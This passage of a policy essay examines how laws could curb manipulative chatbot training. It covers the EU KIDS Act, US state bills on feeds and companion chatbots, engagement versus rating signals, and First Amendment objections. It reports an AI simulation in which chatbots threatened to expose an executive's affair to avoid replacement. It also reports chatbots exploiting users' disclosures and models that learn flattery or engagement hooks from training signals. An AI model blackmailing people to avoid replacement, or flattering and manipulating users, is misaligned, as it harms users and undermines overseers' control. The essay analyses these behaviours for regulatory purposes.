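The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is stricter but protects only minors. It would bar children under 13 from social media and limit those aged 13 and 14 to an hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

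The term "system behaviours" would probably cover a reproachful goodbye that a chatbot had learned. However, Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 does not expressly address training, even though training can produce the agreeable, humanlike replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. Providers would instead have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small, monitor them afterwards.

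That requires them to predict when attachment will become dependency. A companion chatbot that tells a child it missed them may do no harm the first time, and may become harmful only after months of repetition. A regulator could act sooner under a rule that forbade companies to reward a chatbot for how often a child comes back.

Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. This limit would make it harder for a chatbot to base a plea on something a child confided last week, but the chatbot could still exploit what the child reveals in the current conversation, as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations did with their users.

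The closest existing rule on the signal a model is trained to maximise is non-binding guidance on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission published these guidelines in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). For recommendations to minors, they favour signals that users give deliberately, such as stated interests and feedback, over viewing time and clicks. Article 28 does not cover a chatbot that is not part of a platform. The guidelines also rest on the assumption that deliberate feedback is the safer signal, which is less certain for a chatbot that can flatter the person giving it.

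### Feeds and rewards in American states

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Broadly, the laws define such a feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, so a regulator does not have to prove that a particular feed is addictive. But a platform could probably still show all minors the most popular videos overall, because the laws restrict personalisation, not attempts to hold attention. The laws also apply to material that users share, so they do not cover a chatbot's own replies.

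An early version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging people to use it more. Legislators removed this clause before passing the bill. The clause covered the chatbot's behaviour, not its training, but a company that trained its chatbot to maximise conversation length would have struggled to comply.

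Another Californian bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of certain safety limits, or agreement with the child ahead of accuracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. In Virginia, a House bill and a Senate bill on companion chatbots and minors failed in 2026. The legislature's technology commission then studied the subject, as its chief policy analyst explains in the interview *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026).

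### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of training

A legislature could also restrict the text a model is first trained on. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes "datarails", which would prohibit developers from training models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would cover work on loss aversion (the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains) and anchoring (the influence of the first number a person hears on their later judgements).

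Removing psychology from a model's training text might make the model less useful to someone who asks it to design a manipulative campaign. It would do little to stop the model from learning to persuade during training, because the model could still write a sad goodbye by chance and be rewarded for it.

Novels, advertisements and ordinary conversations also contain a lot of manipulation. Skladany opens with an Anthropic simulation in which chatbots threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. A model doesn't need neuroscience to write such a threat, because blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot.

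The exclusion would have drawbacks as well. A model trained without material on loss aversion could not alert a customer to a sales pitch that exploits it, and one trained without neuroscience would be less useful to doctors. Developers would also have to decide whether to remove every newspaper article and textbook chapter that mentions the research.

Narrower rules limit the use of data about particular people. In its *Response Digital Fairness Act*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends that companies turn off emotion-based personalisation by default for children, and expects the technology to reach companion chatbots soon. The Digital Fairness Act would forbid advertisers from targeting people using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health data. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option also included a wider ban on personalised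 advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits this ban.

### Three models and three signals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to spend $3,000 on stock for a market stall. The chatbot could list the risks frankly, praise the idea, or list the risks and hint that it has one more tip to share. The figures in the table are invented.

| Reply | Further messages | Users who approve at once | Users who approve a month later |
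|---|---|---|---|
| Frank list of risks | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Praise for the idea | 5 | 80% | 50% |
| Frank list and a hint | 8 | 58% | 68% |

A model trained to maximise session length would learn to give the hint. A ban on training with engagement signals would cover this model, and an inspector could find the violation in the training code.

A model trained on immediate ratings would learn to praise the idea. Its developer could truthfully say that it does not train for engagement, even though praise also draws more messages than the frank list. A user who enjoys the compliment may approve of the answer without realising why, so the training signal includes an implicit response. The GPT-4o update used immediate ratings, so a law that banned only engagement signals would not have covered the best-documented case of a chatbot becoming more flattering.

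A model trained on ratings collected a month later would learn to give the frank list. By then users know how much stock they sold, and the pleasure of the compliment has probably faded. The delay helps most when users can see the result of the advice within the month and connect it with the chatbot.

Delayed ratings can still mislead if disappointed users leave. Of 100 people who received praise, 50 would approve a month later. Suppose half of these satisfied users answer the survey, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do, because most of them lost money and deleted the app. The company receives 25 good ratings and 5 bad ones, an approval rate of 83%. People who received the frank list lost nothing, so satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer, and the rate stays at 70%. Training would then favour praise, even though fewer people approve of it. The company could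 reduce this error by surveying everyone who received the advice, including people who no longer use the app.

Waiting a month to ask users for a rating also does not reveal influence that they cannot report. Someone whose stall fails may blame the weather rather than the model. A lonely user who has come to depend on a companion may rate it more highly after a month than on the first day, and a voter whose opinion was changed by a conversation will judge that conversation by the new opinion. Delayed ratings are also hard to use. If a user has received 500 replies in a month, one overall rating does not identify which of them helped, and users would not have the patience to rate each one.

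### Objections to regulating the signal

A company barred from training on session length could train on "depth of conversation" instead, which rises with the number of messages. An anti-circumvention rule like Article 29 would help, but a regulator would still need a way to recognise a substitute. The regulator could score pairs of conversations in which users got the same help, one in three messages and the other in twelve. If the new measure consistently favours the longer conversation, it rewards length. This test works for simple requests but is harder to apply to a companion app, where conversation may be the service itself.

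Ratings also make models useful. In the earlier worked example, accuracy added twice as much to an answer's score as flattery did, so a company that abandoned ratings would give up the larger benefit to avoid the smaller harm. Even session length can be a reasonable signal for a tutor whose students give up too early. A legislature could ban engagement signals in companion apps, where the risk is greatest, and allow ratings elsewhere if companies test for biases and correct them. But companies can test only for biases that somebody has thought of, so the rule would lose much of its advantage over a list of banned techniques when applied to ratings.

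Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an inspection need not be public. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect confidential business information they obtain under it. A company could tell the public which kinds of reaction it trains on and show the exact weight given to each only to the regulator. The drawback is that outside researchers would have to trust the regulator's account of those weights.

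Some persuasion does not come from a training signal. A model may plead or flatter because people do so in the text it first learned from, or because a developer instructed it to. A rule on training signals would leave this behaviour in place and only keep the company from amplifying it. In the worked example on flattery, 10% of answers would flatter the user instead of 45%. That reduction is worth having, but it would not protect users who still receive flattering answers.

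In the United States, companies could also argue that the rule violates their freedom of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. Vermont had restricted the records because they made marketing more persuasive, and the Court treated this as a burden on speech. A law that singled out training for "persuasion" might fail for the same reason. A limit on rewarding a chatbot for minutes of use, whatever it talks about, would be easier to defend.

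The Court has also left some room for such a limit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select posts according to their own standards, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law on feeds. A chatbot company could reply that it trains on its own written standards as well as on users' reactions, so the model expresses the company's views. Even if that is a good argument for protecting the standards, it is a poor one for protecting a training score based on how many minutes people spend with the chatbot.
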